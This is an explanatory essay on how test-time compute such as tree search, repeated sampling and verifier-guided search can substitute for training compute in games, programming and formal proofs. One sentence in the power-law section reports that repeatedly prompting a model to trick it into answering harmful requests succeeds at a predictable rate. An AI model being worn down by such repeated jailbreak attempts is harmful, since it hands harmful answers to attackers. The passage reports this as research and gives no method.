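### A language model inside a tree search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called MAV entirely on games written as text. It has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it can't hold a conversation. It can list the legal moves in a position with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can write the position that results from a given move.

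MAV can therefore supply everything a tree search needs. In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, an ordinary program runs the Monte Carlo tree search, calls the model at each step, and rules out any branch where the model's output is unreadable. The model updated positions correctly 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated boards unlike those in real games.

Search improved the model's play in all four games tested. The table gives the Elo gained over playing without search (Chess960 is chess with a shuffled starting position):

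| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +68 | +99 | +244 | +171 |
| 250 | +175 | +154 | +330 | +289 |
| 500 | +225 | +228 | +347 | +335 |
| 1,000 | +266 | +283 | +401 | |
| 2,000 | +340 | +324 | | |

The gains in the last two columns are somewhat too large, because the versions without search used a cruder way of reading the model's estimates, which lost them about 50 points in chess. In Hex, the search also used the real rules, because the model had not been trained enough on tracking positions.

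Beyond the first 100 simulations, chess strength rose by about 210 Elo per tenfold increase in search. Hex strength rose by about 235 Elo, compared with roughly 420 in Jones's experiment. The two Hex experiments used different opponents and training methods, so the language model may not be the cause of the gap. Each simulation also takes far more computation, because writing out a chessboard requires at least 64 tokens, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, which is about 80,000 times as many as one node took in Jones's experiment.

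Search can add far more to a weaker chess network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system trained with limited compute whose rating rises from about 1,700 without search to 3,250 at its deepest search setting, a gain of about 1,550 points. MAV already rated about 2,900 without search, partly because it had learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which gave it much of what a search could have found.

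Schultz and colleagues trained only two sizes of model, so their results don't give a usable exchange rate. By the 6ND rule, the larger model took about 4.3 times the training compute of the smaller, yet it played only 58 points better. If the smaller model gained as much from search as the larger one, it could close that gap with about twice the simulations. Each simulation would take 2.7 times less compute, so the smaller model would need less compute both to train and to run.

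### Search written out as text

Schultz and colleagues also trained MAV to do the search itself. In this internal search, the model writes out a tree of moves and replies, evaluates the final positions, carries the results back up the tree and names its move, all in a single answer. It learned this from example search trees with Stockfish's evaluations. In one position, its first choice was not a winning move, but after searching one step further along its three best options, it found the only one that was.

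The model's rating rose as it wrote larger search trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. But Schultz and colleagues had trained it to search this way. General reasoning models develop their own way of thinking about a game, which seems to work differently.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play a version of four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each chain of reasoning into a tree of the moves considered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b considered more moves and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Since the weights were identical, the extra thinking must account for the improvement.

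Looking further ahead doesn't seem to have helped. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did no better. The models looked only 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, compared with 4 to 6 for humans.

Chen and colleagues then used the tree to predict each move. One formula carried values back from the deepest positions, as a chess program does, while a second used only the value of the position right after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for every model. When only one formula was right, it was the second in 1,236 of 1,748 cases. Tests that deleted paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the deeper lookahead had little influence on the choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

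More thinking still improves play. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. But the level of play was low, and the best rating, 758 for o3 at low effort, was only slightly above the average chess.com player's. Those models are now old, so the comparison between effort levels is more informative than the ratings.

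Even tic-tac-toe shows the difference between describing a search and running one. It has at most 362,880 sequences of moves, and a short program can check them all. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gives the share of optimal moves for two small OpenAI models against a perfect opponent:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tokens per move | Optimal moves |
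|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Low | 1,055 | 73% |
| | Medium | 3,527 | 84% |
| | High | 7,248 | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 351 | 76% |
| | Medium | 763 | 89% |
| | High | 1,899 | 92% |

GPT-5 nano at high effort plays about as well as GPT-5 mini at medium effort, but writes 9.5 times as many tokens. More thinking does replace a better model here, but we can't calculate an exchange rate without the models' sizes and training compute.

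### What the substitution needs

Search can work without exact rules, as MuZero in Go and MAV in chess both show. It can also work without full information if the hidden possibilities are few enough to handle. The network doesn't have to learn from its own searches either. MAV learned from a chess engine's evaluations, and poker blueprints come from solving a simplified game.

For search, having few legal moves probably matters less than having a good way to narrow them down. No-limit poker allows so many bet sizes that the two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Brown and Sandholm's programs plan for a few sizes and solve the position again if the opponent bets a different amount. In Sokoban, search could try all five possible actions but still failed because the estimates were bad.

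Search does seem to need reliable estimates, at least for the positions it reaches. Brown similarly argues in the Latent Space interview that long reasoning would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. To help, search must also find something that the trained network misses, which it did in Go but hardly at all in most of the Atari games.

The only feature that all of these experiments kept is an exact final result. MuZero learned from true scores, every poker hand ends with money won or lost, and the engine evaluations behind MAV are based on the rules of chess. A language model writing an essay or giving advice has no such result to learn from, so its training and search may both depend on a fallible judge.

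## How far can repeated sampling replace a stronger model when answers can be checked exactly?

A language model working on formal proofs or computer programs can get feedback almost as exact as the final result of a game. Test suites provide this feedback for programs, and the checker built into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, provides it for proofs. The simplest way to use test-time compute is repeated sampling, where the model makes many attempts and the tests or proof checker pick out any that work. How much training this can replace depends on how fast coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises with the number of attempts.

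### Why coverage rises slowly

Write p for the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Then

coverage at k attempts = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 5%, it is 0.6% after a hundred attempts and about 5 in 10²³ after a thousand.

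Coverage rises far more slowly if the problems differ a lot in difficulty. Here are five invented problems, each ten times harder than the one before:

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.00005 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% | 49% |
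| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 88% |

Coverage rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 percentage points, or one more problem out of five. The easier problems are already solved, and more attempts barely help yet on the harder ones.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

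Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found much the same pattern in real models. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not the poker researcher Noam Brown.) They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), competition mathematics stated in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and programming contests (CodeContests). The fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, was fixing reported faults in real software. For this they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per fault, because each attempt is a long exchange with editing tools.

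With one attempt each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat these three models on every task. With enough attempts, all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Coverage often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues also tested smaller models, some of which gained enormously:

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
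| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

The last row is the least convincing. MATH has no automatic checker, so a problem there counts as covered if at least one final answer matches the answer key. A tiny model that produces 10,000 short answers will get some right by luck, which a proof checker would rule out. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but a much stronger model wrote those solutions, and the problems were easier.

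In the 56% SWE-bench result, a fault counted as solved if any of the 250 edits passed the project's own tests for that fault. A programmer fixing a new fault wouldn't have those tests, so the result is not a clear win over the best single-attempt system at the time, which solved 43%. Bradley Brown's thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (2025), describes a system that works without the project's tests. It chooses among ten candidate edits using tests that the model writes and the model's own judgement. This recovers just over half the gap between single-attempt performance and coverage.

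### When cheap attempts beat an expensive one

On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per fault, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These are 2024 prices, which depend on profit margins as well as compute. The comparison also takes the project's tests as given.

Meta trained the two Llama models on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took nearly nine times as much training compute. It also takes nearly nine times as many operations to generate each token. On MiniF2F-MATH, MATH and GSM8K, the smaller model had higher coverage at every fixed budget of inference operations. The exchange rate on these benchmarks is negative, because the model with less training compute also needed less test-time compute to reach the same coverage. On CodeContests, the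 larger model almost always had higher coverage for the same number of operations, so the rate is positive.

MiniF2F-MATH and CodeContests both have automatic checkers, but comparing the same two models gives opposite results on the two benchmarks. An automatic checker alone therefore doesn't determine the exchange rate between training compute and thinking compute.

Results are more regular within a task. For models of the same family, the coverage curves have nearly the same S-shape and differ mainly in their horizontal position. Using a better model therefore has about the same effect as multiplying the weaker model's attempts by a fixed factor. If one attempt by the large model matches 20 by the small one, then ten attempts by the large model match about 200 by the small one. This resembles Hex, where a single slope described the equal-performance curves at different levels of play.

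### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues fitted most of their coverage curves with a formula equivalent to

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. When coverage is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of the number of attempts. On MATH, the coverage of the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The unsolved share fell by a factor of eleven while the number of attempts rose by a factor of a hundred, so b is about 0.5.

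Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how repeated sampling can produce a power law when failures on each problem should fall exponentially. They found that the individual curves for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems were indeed exponential. The power law appears only in the average and comes from the hardest problems.

After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate per attempt below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks in proportion to p^b as p approaches zero, then the unsolved share after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that the unsolved share follows this power law only if the success rates have a tail of this form near zero. A small b means a heavy tail, with many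 problems that the model solves extremely rarely.

When a model is repeatedly prompted to trick it into answering harmful requests, the average success rate usually follows the same power law, but for one Llama model it rose faster than any power law. This exception supports the explanation, because every request in the set had worked within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average.

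This regularity makes the results of sampling fairly predictable. Brown's thesis used 1,000 attempts to forecast coverage at 10,000, with an average error of 3.84%. The formula fits poorly on MiniF2F-MATH, the task with the strictest checker, and leaving that task out reduces the average error to 2.53%.

### Drawing numbers against an opponent

Jones's toy model of Hex, in which the highest random draw wins, also treats compute as a number of tries. When the opponent draws once and the player draws k times, the game is equivalent to repeated sampling on a set of problems with evenly spread success rates, because the chance p that a single draw beats the opponent's number is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k over p gives a failure rate of 1/(k + 1), which for large k is the power law with b = 1.

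Real problem sets can have far heavier tails of very hard problems. A hundred times more attempts multiplied the smaller Llama model's odds of solving a MATH problem by 13, whereas a hundred times more search in Hex multiplies the odds of winning by about 130, based on Jones's slopes.

The analogy fails because the toy game has an opponent and a proof does not. If both players in the game get ten times more draws, neither gains anything. A proof doesn't get harder when the prover makes more attempts, so nothing cancels the gain. But coverage cannot exceed 100%, while an Elo rating can keep rising for as long as stronger opponents exist. "500 Elo per tenfold" and "20 points of coverage per tenfold" are therefore different kinds of quantity, even though both give straight lines.

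Unlike tree search, independent sampling also makes no use of earlier tries, so the ten-thousandth attempt is no better aimed than the first.

### Six orders of magnitude for three

The largest published estimate of this trade comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), whose results Epoch AI reprints. They estimated that on tasks where checking answers takes little compute, six orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute. At that limit, replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes an average of 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute, compared with 1.2 in Hex, but the trade covers a much larger range. Where checking takes a lot of compute, they estimated that the trade spans 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which replace one of training compute.

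These figures come from equal-performance curves for existing systems. The span includes only points where replacing another order of magnitude of training compute takes fewer than six orders of magnitude of inference compute. The rate of 2 is therefore an average over the span, and the trade may get much worse towards the end.

Their main example of resampling was AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. Its solve rate rose about linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, up to a million per problem. AlphaCode's five models ranged from 0.3 to 41 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, the largest took roughly 400 times the training compute of the smallest, so the results don't cover a thousandfold difference in training compute.

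If the thousandfold saving in training came equally from a smaller network and less text, each sample would take about 30 times fewer operations. A million times the inference compute would then be enough for about 30 million samples. Villalobos and Atkinson warned about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and expected few economically important tasks to allow such easy checking. The estimate is best read as an upper limit for unusually favourable tasks.

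### Thousands of attempts at harder problems

Newer experiments use harder problems and models trained to reason. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated up to 5,000 programs for each part of each problem in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Of the four open-weight models they compared, only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would reach a gold medal if every program could be submitted.

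The models also responded differently to sampling. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was ahead of the smaller gpt-oss-20b with few samples and behind it with many. A fixed multiple of attempts may describe the difference between models in one family, but it can't describe two models whose curves cross. Their exchange rate depends on the score at which we compare them, and so can which model needs fewer attempts to reach it.

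The contest allows only 50 submissions per problem. Within that limit, Samadi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 332 to 447 out of 600 by increasing the number of samples from 50 to 5,000. They chose which programs to submit by grouping those that behaved alike and having the model judge between the groups. Submitting a random 50 of the 5,000 programs scored 300, so the extra samples did not help without a good way to choose among them.

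They also describe how OpenAI's models reached gold on the previous year's problems. A version of o1 specialised for the contest needed up to 10,000 samples per problem, while the later o3 needed 1,000 and a simpler selection method. Better training reduced the number of samples needed by about a factor of ten, but we can't calculate an exchange rate without both models' training budgets.

Formal proof gives a stricter test, since Lean checks every attempt. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their 32-billion-parameter prover on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems. It solved 59 with 64 attempts per problem and 93 with 2,048, a gain of about 23 problems per tenfold increase in attempts. If that rate held, solving half the set would take around 10¹⁴ attempts per problem.

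Better training helped far more than this. The same project's 4-billion-parameter model solved 86.1% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts, against 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On the same benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter prover reached 93.0% with 2,048 attempts, slightly above the 92.2% that an earlier prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, reached with 8,192.

However, more compute went into these provers than their parameter counts suggest. To build the training set, Leang and colleagues had Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt each statement twice and kept the proofs that Lean accepted. Repeated sampling with a checker was therefore part of the compute used to train the small prover, just as Stockfish's searches were part of the compute used to train the chess network.

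### Does coverage have a ceiling?

In principle, unlimited attempts would eventually produce any proof, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to every possible text. In practice, that probability may be too small to matter. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because the models had seen too little code in training. For a single problem, 10,000 straight failures show only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.03%, so the problem could need 100,000 attempts or 10³⁰.

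We learn even less from small experiments. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports uniformly low success for a small Lean prover given 16 attempts at each of 4,028 new lemmas. We would see that result whether coverage had stalled or was climbing slowly.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing models from several families before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can compute. The trained models' reasoning paths were already present among the base models' samples. The base models could also solve some problems that the trained ones no longer could.

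On this account, reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent without adding new ones, so repeated sampling from the base model can replace it almost completely. The practical limit is then what the base model learned before reinforcement learning. This is plausible for the models tested, which date from early 2025, but longer reinforcement learning might still find solutions the base model would essentially never produce.

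An imperfect checker also limits the accuracy of repeated sampling. Suppose a sampled program is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability f. The first program to pass is correct with probability p / (p + f), however many attempts came before it. If p and f are both one in a thousand, half of the accepted programs are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes this argument about unit tests and concludes that no amount of compute removes the limit. The limit matters most on hard problems, where p is small and even rare false passes can outnumber correct answers. Lean avoids false passes as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

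Long answers are harder to reach by sampling alone. *A short comment on AlphaCode* notes that the system needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with programs of about 20 lines, and suggests that 200-line programs might need 10⁶⁰. If each 20-line stretch is right once in a million attempts, ten stretches in a row are right once in (10⁶)¹⁰ attempts. Training reduces the number of samples needed by making each stretch more reliable. A checker that can approve each stretch separately also reduces it, because ten separate searches of a million attempts take only ten million in total.

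*MerLean-Prover* (2026) runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in a loop that revises its plan and tries again, and it proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Opus 4.7 is much stronger than small provers, so the result doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

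## Is a fixed budget better spent on a larger model or on longer thinking?

With an exact checker, a weak model can often catch up with a stronger one by making more attempts. A developer deciding what to build, however, has to split one compute budget between training and thinking, so training a smaller model leaves more compute for it to think longer. Snell and colleagues were the first to test this choice in language models while holding total compute equal.

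### Two ways for a small model to use more compute

Snell and colleagues tested the small model, Google's PaLM 2-S*, on 500 problems from MATH. They fine-tuned it to use extra compute in two ways.

One method was revision, in which the model rewrites its answer with up to four earlier attempts in its context. It learned to do this from sequences of wrong answers followed by a correct one. Its answers improved gradually with each revision, well beyond the fourth. But it also changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so a verifier or a majority vote had to pick the best answer from the whole sequence.

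The other was search guided by a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. To train it without human labels, Snell and colleagues had the language model finish partial solutions many times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In beam search, the language model proposes several first steps, the verifier scores them, and the model continues from the best ones. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

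The paper also tested lookahead search, which writes up to three further steps before scoring the current one. It is the closest of the tested methods to the tree search used in game programs, and it generally did worst for the compute it used. More thorough search seems to have found more solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly, since some of the solutions it favoured were padded with repetitive steps or were only one or two steps long.

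To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each question from the small model and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right. The best method depended on the group. Beam search got worse with more compute on the two easiest groups, beat best-of-n on the next two, and made little progress on the hardest. Revising a single answer repeatedly worked best on easy questions, while harder questions also needed several separate attempts. Choosing the best method for each group matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute.

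### How much extra thinking the small model can afford

Suppose the small model has N parameters and trains on D_pre tokens. Over its lifetime, it would generate D_inf tokens if it answered every question once. By the usual rules, training takes X = 6N·D_pre operations and answering takes Y = 2N·D_inf.

A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, multiplies both costs by M, for a total of M(X + Y). If the small model thinks m times as much as it would for single answers, its total is X + mY. Setting the totals equal gives

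m = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

Since X/Y = 3·D_pre/D_inf, we can write R for the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, D_inf/D_pre, and get

m = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term is the compute saved on each answer by using a smaller network, and the second is the compute saved on training, divided among all the answers. With M = 14, the multiplier is 14 + 39/0.16 = 258 at R = 0.16, and 14 + 39/22 = 15.8 at R = 22.

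| R | Extra thinking for the small model | Exchange rate at which the two models tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× | 1.10 |
| 0.79 | 63× | 0.57 |
| 22 | 15.8× | 0.05 |

The last column converts each comparison into an exchange rate. The large model uses 14 times as many operations per token, so a small model that generates 258 times as many tokens uses 258/14, or about 18, times the large model's compute per question. Replacing a factor of 14 in training compute with a factor of 18 in thinking compute gives an exchange rate of log 18 / log 14, or 1.10. At R = 0.16, the small model is the better use of the budget if the true rate is below 1.10. At R = 22, it is better only if it needs hardly any more operations per question than the large model.

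At the Hex rate of 1.18, the small model would need about 315 times as much thinking and would narrowly lose even at R = 0.16.

R might be low for a developer who uses a model mainly to generate training data for its successor, but it is much higher for a popular chatbot. Epoch AI quotes an old estimate by OpenAI's Sam Altman of about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, and compares it with training sets of around 10 trillion tokens. If one model had served all those tokens, R would have been 3.6 after a year, enough for 25 times as much thinking.

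### Easy questions favour thinking and hard ones favour size

On the easiest questions, the small model did better even when R was high. On questions of medium difficulty, thinking was usually the better use of compute when R was low, but the larger model was often better when R was high. On the hardest questions, the larger model was better.

There is therefore no single exchange rate for MATH. The rate is below about 0.05 on the easiest questions and above 1.1 on the hardest, where it may not exist because no amount of thinking that Snell and colleagues tried was enough. In Hex, one rate described both weak and strong play. Part of the difference arises because Snell and colleagues defined the hardest group as the questions that the small model almost never gets right.

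Several features of the comparison favour the small model:

- Estimating difficulty took 2,048 answers per question, eight times the largest search budget of 256, and none of this counts towards the total. The final comparison also used the correct answers to sort the questions.
- The search budget counts the answers generated but leaves out the operations the verifier uses to score them.
- The large model gave one answer, with no extra thinking of its own.
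- All of the large model's extra training compute went into parameters. Dividing it between parameters and text would probably have produced a stronger rival.

The large model's wins on hard questions are therefore more convincing than the small model's wins on easy ones.

### Ignoring the training bill

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked the narrower question of which model size to use when the models already exist and only inference compute matters. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on school word problems (GSM8K). They also compared the 7 and 34 billion parameter versions of Llemma, a model specialised for mathematics, on both GSM8K and MATH.

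With a small budget, many answers from a small model beat a few from a large one. The small model's accuracy then levelled off and the larger model overtook it. For the Pythia models, the best size N for an inference budget of C operations followed

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

With ten times the budget, the best model is 10^(1/1.19), or about 6.9, times larger, which leaves enough compute for only about 1.45 times as many tokens. Most of a growing inference budget should therefore go into a larger model, even though the paper is better known for its results in favour of small ones. (The 1.19 looks like the Hex rate, but it's a different quantity, because training compute doesn't appear in the formula.)

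Wu and colleagues also prove why accuracy levels off under majority voting among sampled answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. More samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Weighting the votes with a good verifier raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

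One paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llemma model needs about half the compute of the larger Llemma model to reach similar accuracy. However, most of these comparisons used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers, and the compute budgets don't include it. The paper's table lists the same number of operations for majority voting and best-of-n, though only best-of-n uses the reward model.

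This omission could reverse the result. Suppose the small model uses 1 unit of compute to write an answer, the large model uses 4.9, and scoring an answer from either model takes another 4.9. If the small model needs half as much writing compute as the large model, it produces about 2.4 answers for each one from the large model. With scoring included, those 2.4 answers take about 14 units, compared with 9.7 for the large model's one.

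Plain majority voting avoids the problem because it uses no reward model:

| Model | Answers | MATH accuracy | Operations (MATH) | GSM8K accuracy | Operations (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 32 | 41.0% | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 80.0% | 7.4 × 10¹³ |
| Llemma 34B | 8 | 39.9% | 1.52 × 10¹⁴ | 84.3% | 9.0 × 10¹³ |

The small model is slightly better and cheaper on MATH. On GSM8K, the large model gains four points for about 20% more compute.

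Their results on search methods are more reliable, because the methods share a verifier. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than plain sampling at every budget on MATH, probably because it spent so much compute on partial solutions it never finished. Wu and colleagues designed a simpler tree search, REBASE, which continues each partial solution in proportion to its score. With 32 answers from the small Llemma, REBASE reached 46.8% on MATH, while sampling 256 answers reached 45.5% and took seven times the compute.

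### A 3-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, report much larger gaps in size. They let small models search, guided by process reward models of up to 72 billion parameters, while the large models wrote a single chain of reasoning. They tested the models on MATH-500 and on AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems.

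The 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the title beat the 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 by 72.2% to 71.4%, a difference of four problems out of 500, but it needed a search budget of 512 to do so. On AIME24, it solved three problems, compared with seven for the larger model.

The 3-billion-parameter Llama did better than the largest one on both tests, with 75.6% on MATH-500 and nine problems on AIME24. Liu and colleagues report that it also used fewer operations to answer (3.07 × 10¹⁷ against 4.25 × 10¹⁷) and 225 times less training compute. The first figure seems to count only the small model and not the verifier that read its work. The table shows how much this could matter, if the verifier reads every token once and trained on as much text as the small model:

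| Counted on the small side | Training compute of the 405B model, relative to the small side | Thinking compute of the small side, relative to the 405B model | Exchange rate (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model only | 225× | 0.7× | −0.06 |
| With a 7B verifier | 68× | 2.4× | 0.2 |
| With a 72B verifier | 9× | 18× | 1.3 |

These are upper limits because the small model scored higher than the large one and could have matched it with less thinking. Still, the same result could imply anything from a negative exchange rate to one slightly above that of Hex, depending on the verifier and whether we count its training compute. Counting all of that compute toward the small model's total is unfair if many other models share the verifier, but we should still count some of it.

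In another headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model beats DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, but only on AIME24, by 83.3% to 79.8%, or about one problem. It loses on MATH-500. The small model was also trained on 800,000 reasoning samples produced with DeepSeek-R1, so building it required training the larger model first.

Large models also benefit from search, but less than small ones. On MATH-500, search raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 76.8% to 91.0%, and the 72-billion-parameter version from 83.8% to 91.8%. The small model with search beat the large one without it by 7.2 points, and trailed the large one with search by only 0.8 points.

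### Long answers also use memory

The comparisons so far count operations, but a chip generating text also moves data. For each new token, it reads the KV cache, which stores numbers about every earlier token. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model, while the 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 gigabytes. A small model therefore saves much less on a long answer than its parameter count suggests.

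Sadhukhan and colleagues converted the time spent reading this memory into equivalent operations on a recent Nvidia chip and compared the Qwen3 models again on AIME24. By this measure, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at low accuracies. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens. The researchers advise using extra compute first for a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then for longer thinking. The threshold was 7 billion in another family of models and would presumably change with the hardware or with attention that reads less of the cache.

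Small models look better in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025), which compares 19 open models on five mathematics and science tests. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with over 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and used less compute overall. The compute figures include the operations for attention but not the time spent reading memory, and this omission may explain much of the disagreement. The models also differ in age and training, so some of the small ones may do well because of newer methods.

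### The cheapest split between training and inference

If the exchange rate is known, simple calculus gives the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI supposes that b orders of magnitude of training compute can replace a orders of magnitude of inference compute. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for all the answers together. For any number t, the pair

(T × 10^(−bt), I × 10^(at))

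then gives the same performance as (T, I). If (T, I) is already the cheapest pair, a small change in t can't reduce the total, so the derivative of the total must be zero at t = 0:

aI − bT = 0

Rearranging gives T/(T + I) = a/(a + b), the share of compute that should go into training.

In Hex, a = 1.18 and b = 1, so training should get 1.18/2.18, or about 54%, of the total compute. Suppose a developer spends 10 units on training and 90 on play. Increasing training to 29.6 units reduces the play compute needed for the same strength to about 25 units, so the total falls from 100 to about 55. The number of games doesn't affect the share, because doubling it doubles I everywhere and leaves the slope unchanged.

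The split between training and thinking compute isn't very sensitive to the exchange rate between them. At a rate of 0.5, a third of the compute goes to training, and at a rate of 2, two thirds does. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies should spend comparable amounts on each.

The proof uses only the slope at the point where total compute is lowest. But a developer doesn't know that slope in advance and has to rely on a rate measured elsewhere on the curve, which works only if the rate is constant in between. If the rate rises from 1 to 4 along the curve, the formula gives 50% at one end and 80% at the other. The trade must also still be possible at the point of lowest compute. For a Hex program that plays billions of games, the optimum might be less than one node of search per move, which is impossible, so inference would take more than the share the formula gives. If the rate is negative,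 as it was for the two Llama models on MATH, there is no trade-off, and the smaller model uses less compute in total.

A constant exchange rate can't hold forever. In a later article, Epoch AI assumes that output is proportional to inference compute (I) and that a constant rate c links it to training compute (T), and derives a total output proportional to I × T^c. At the Hex rate, doubling both budgets would multiply output by 4.5. With enough chips, the formula implies that a model could generate text using less than one operation per token, which is impossible.

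### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also make a small model better by training it on more text. This costs more once but saves compute on every answer. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022. It predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D increase. Under this law, a fixed training budget gives the lowest loss at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Training on more tokens per parameter than that is called overtraining.

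Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimised total training and inference compute for a fixed loss. They calculated this total as 6ND + 2N × (inference tokens), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer expects to process 10 trillion tokens at inference, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text should reach the same loss as a 30-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule, with 28% less total compute.

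The exchange rate in this example also changes along the curve. The smaller model takes 1.29 times the training compute and 2.2 times less compute per token, for an average rate of 3.1. The rate is infinite at the start of the curve, because the Chinchilla size takes the least compute to train and making the model very slightly smaller adds almost no training compute. It then falls steadily. The 28% saving implies that training makes up about 57% of total compute at the point where the total is lowest, which by Epoch AI's rule means a rate of about 1.3 there. With the average of 3.1, the formula would have given training a 76% share.

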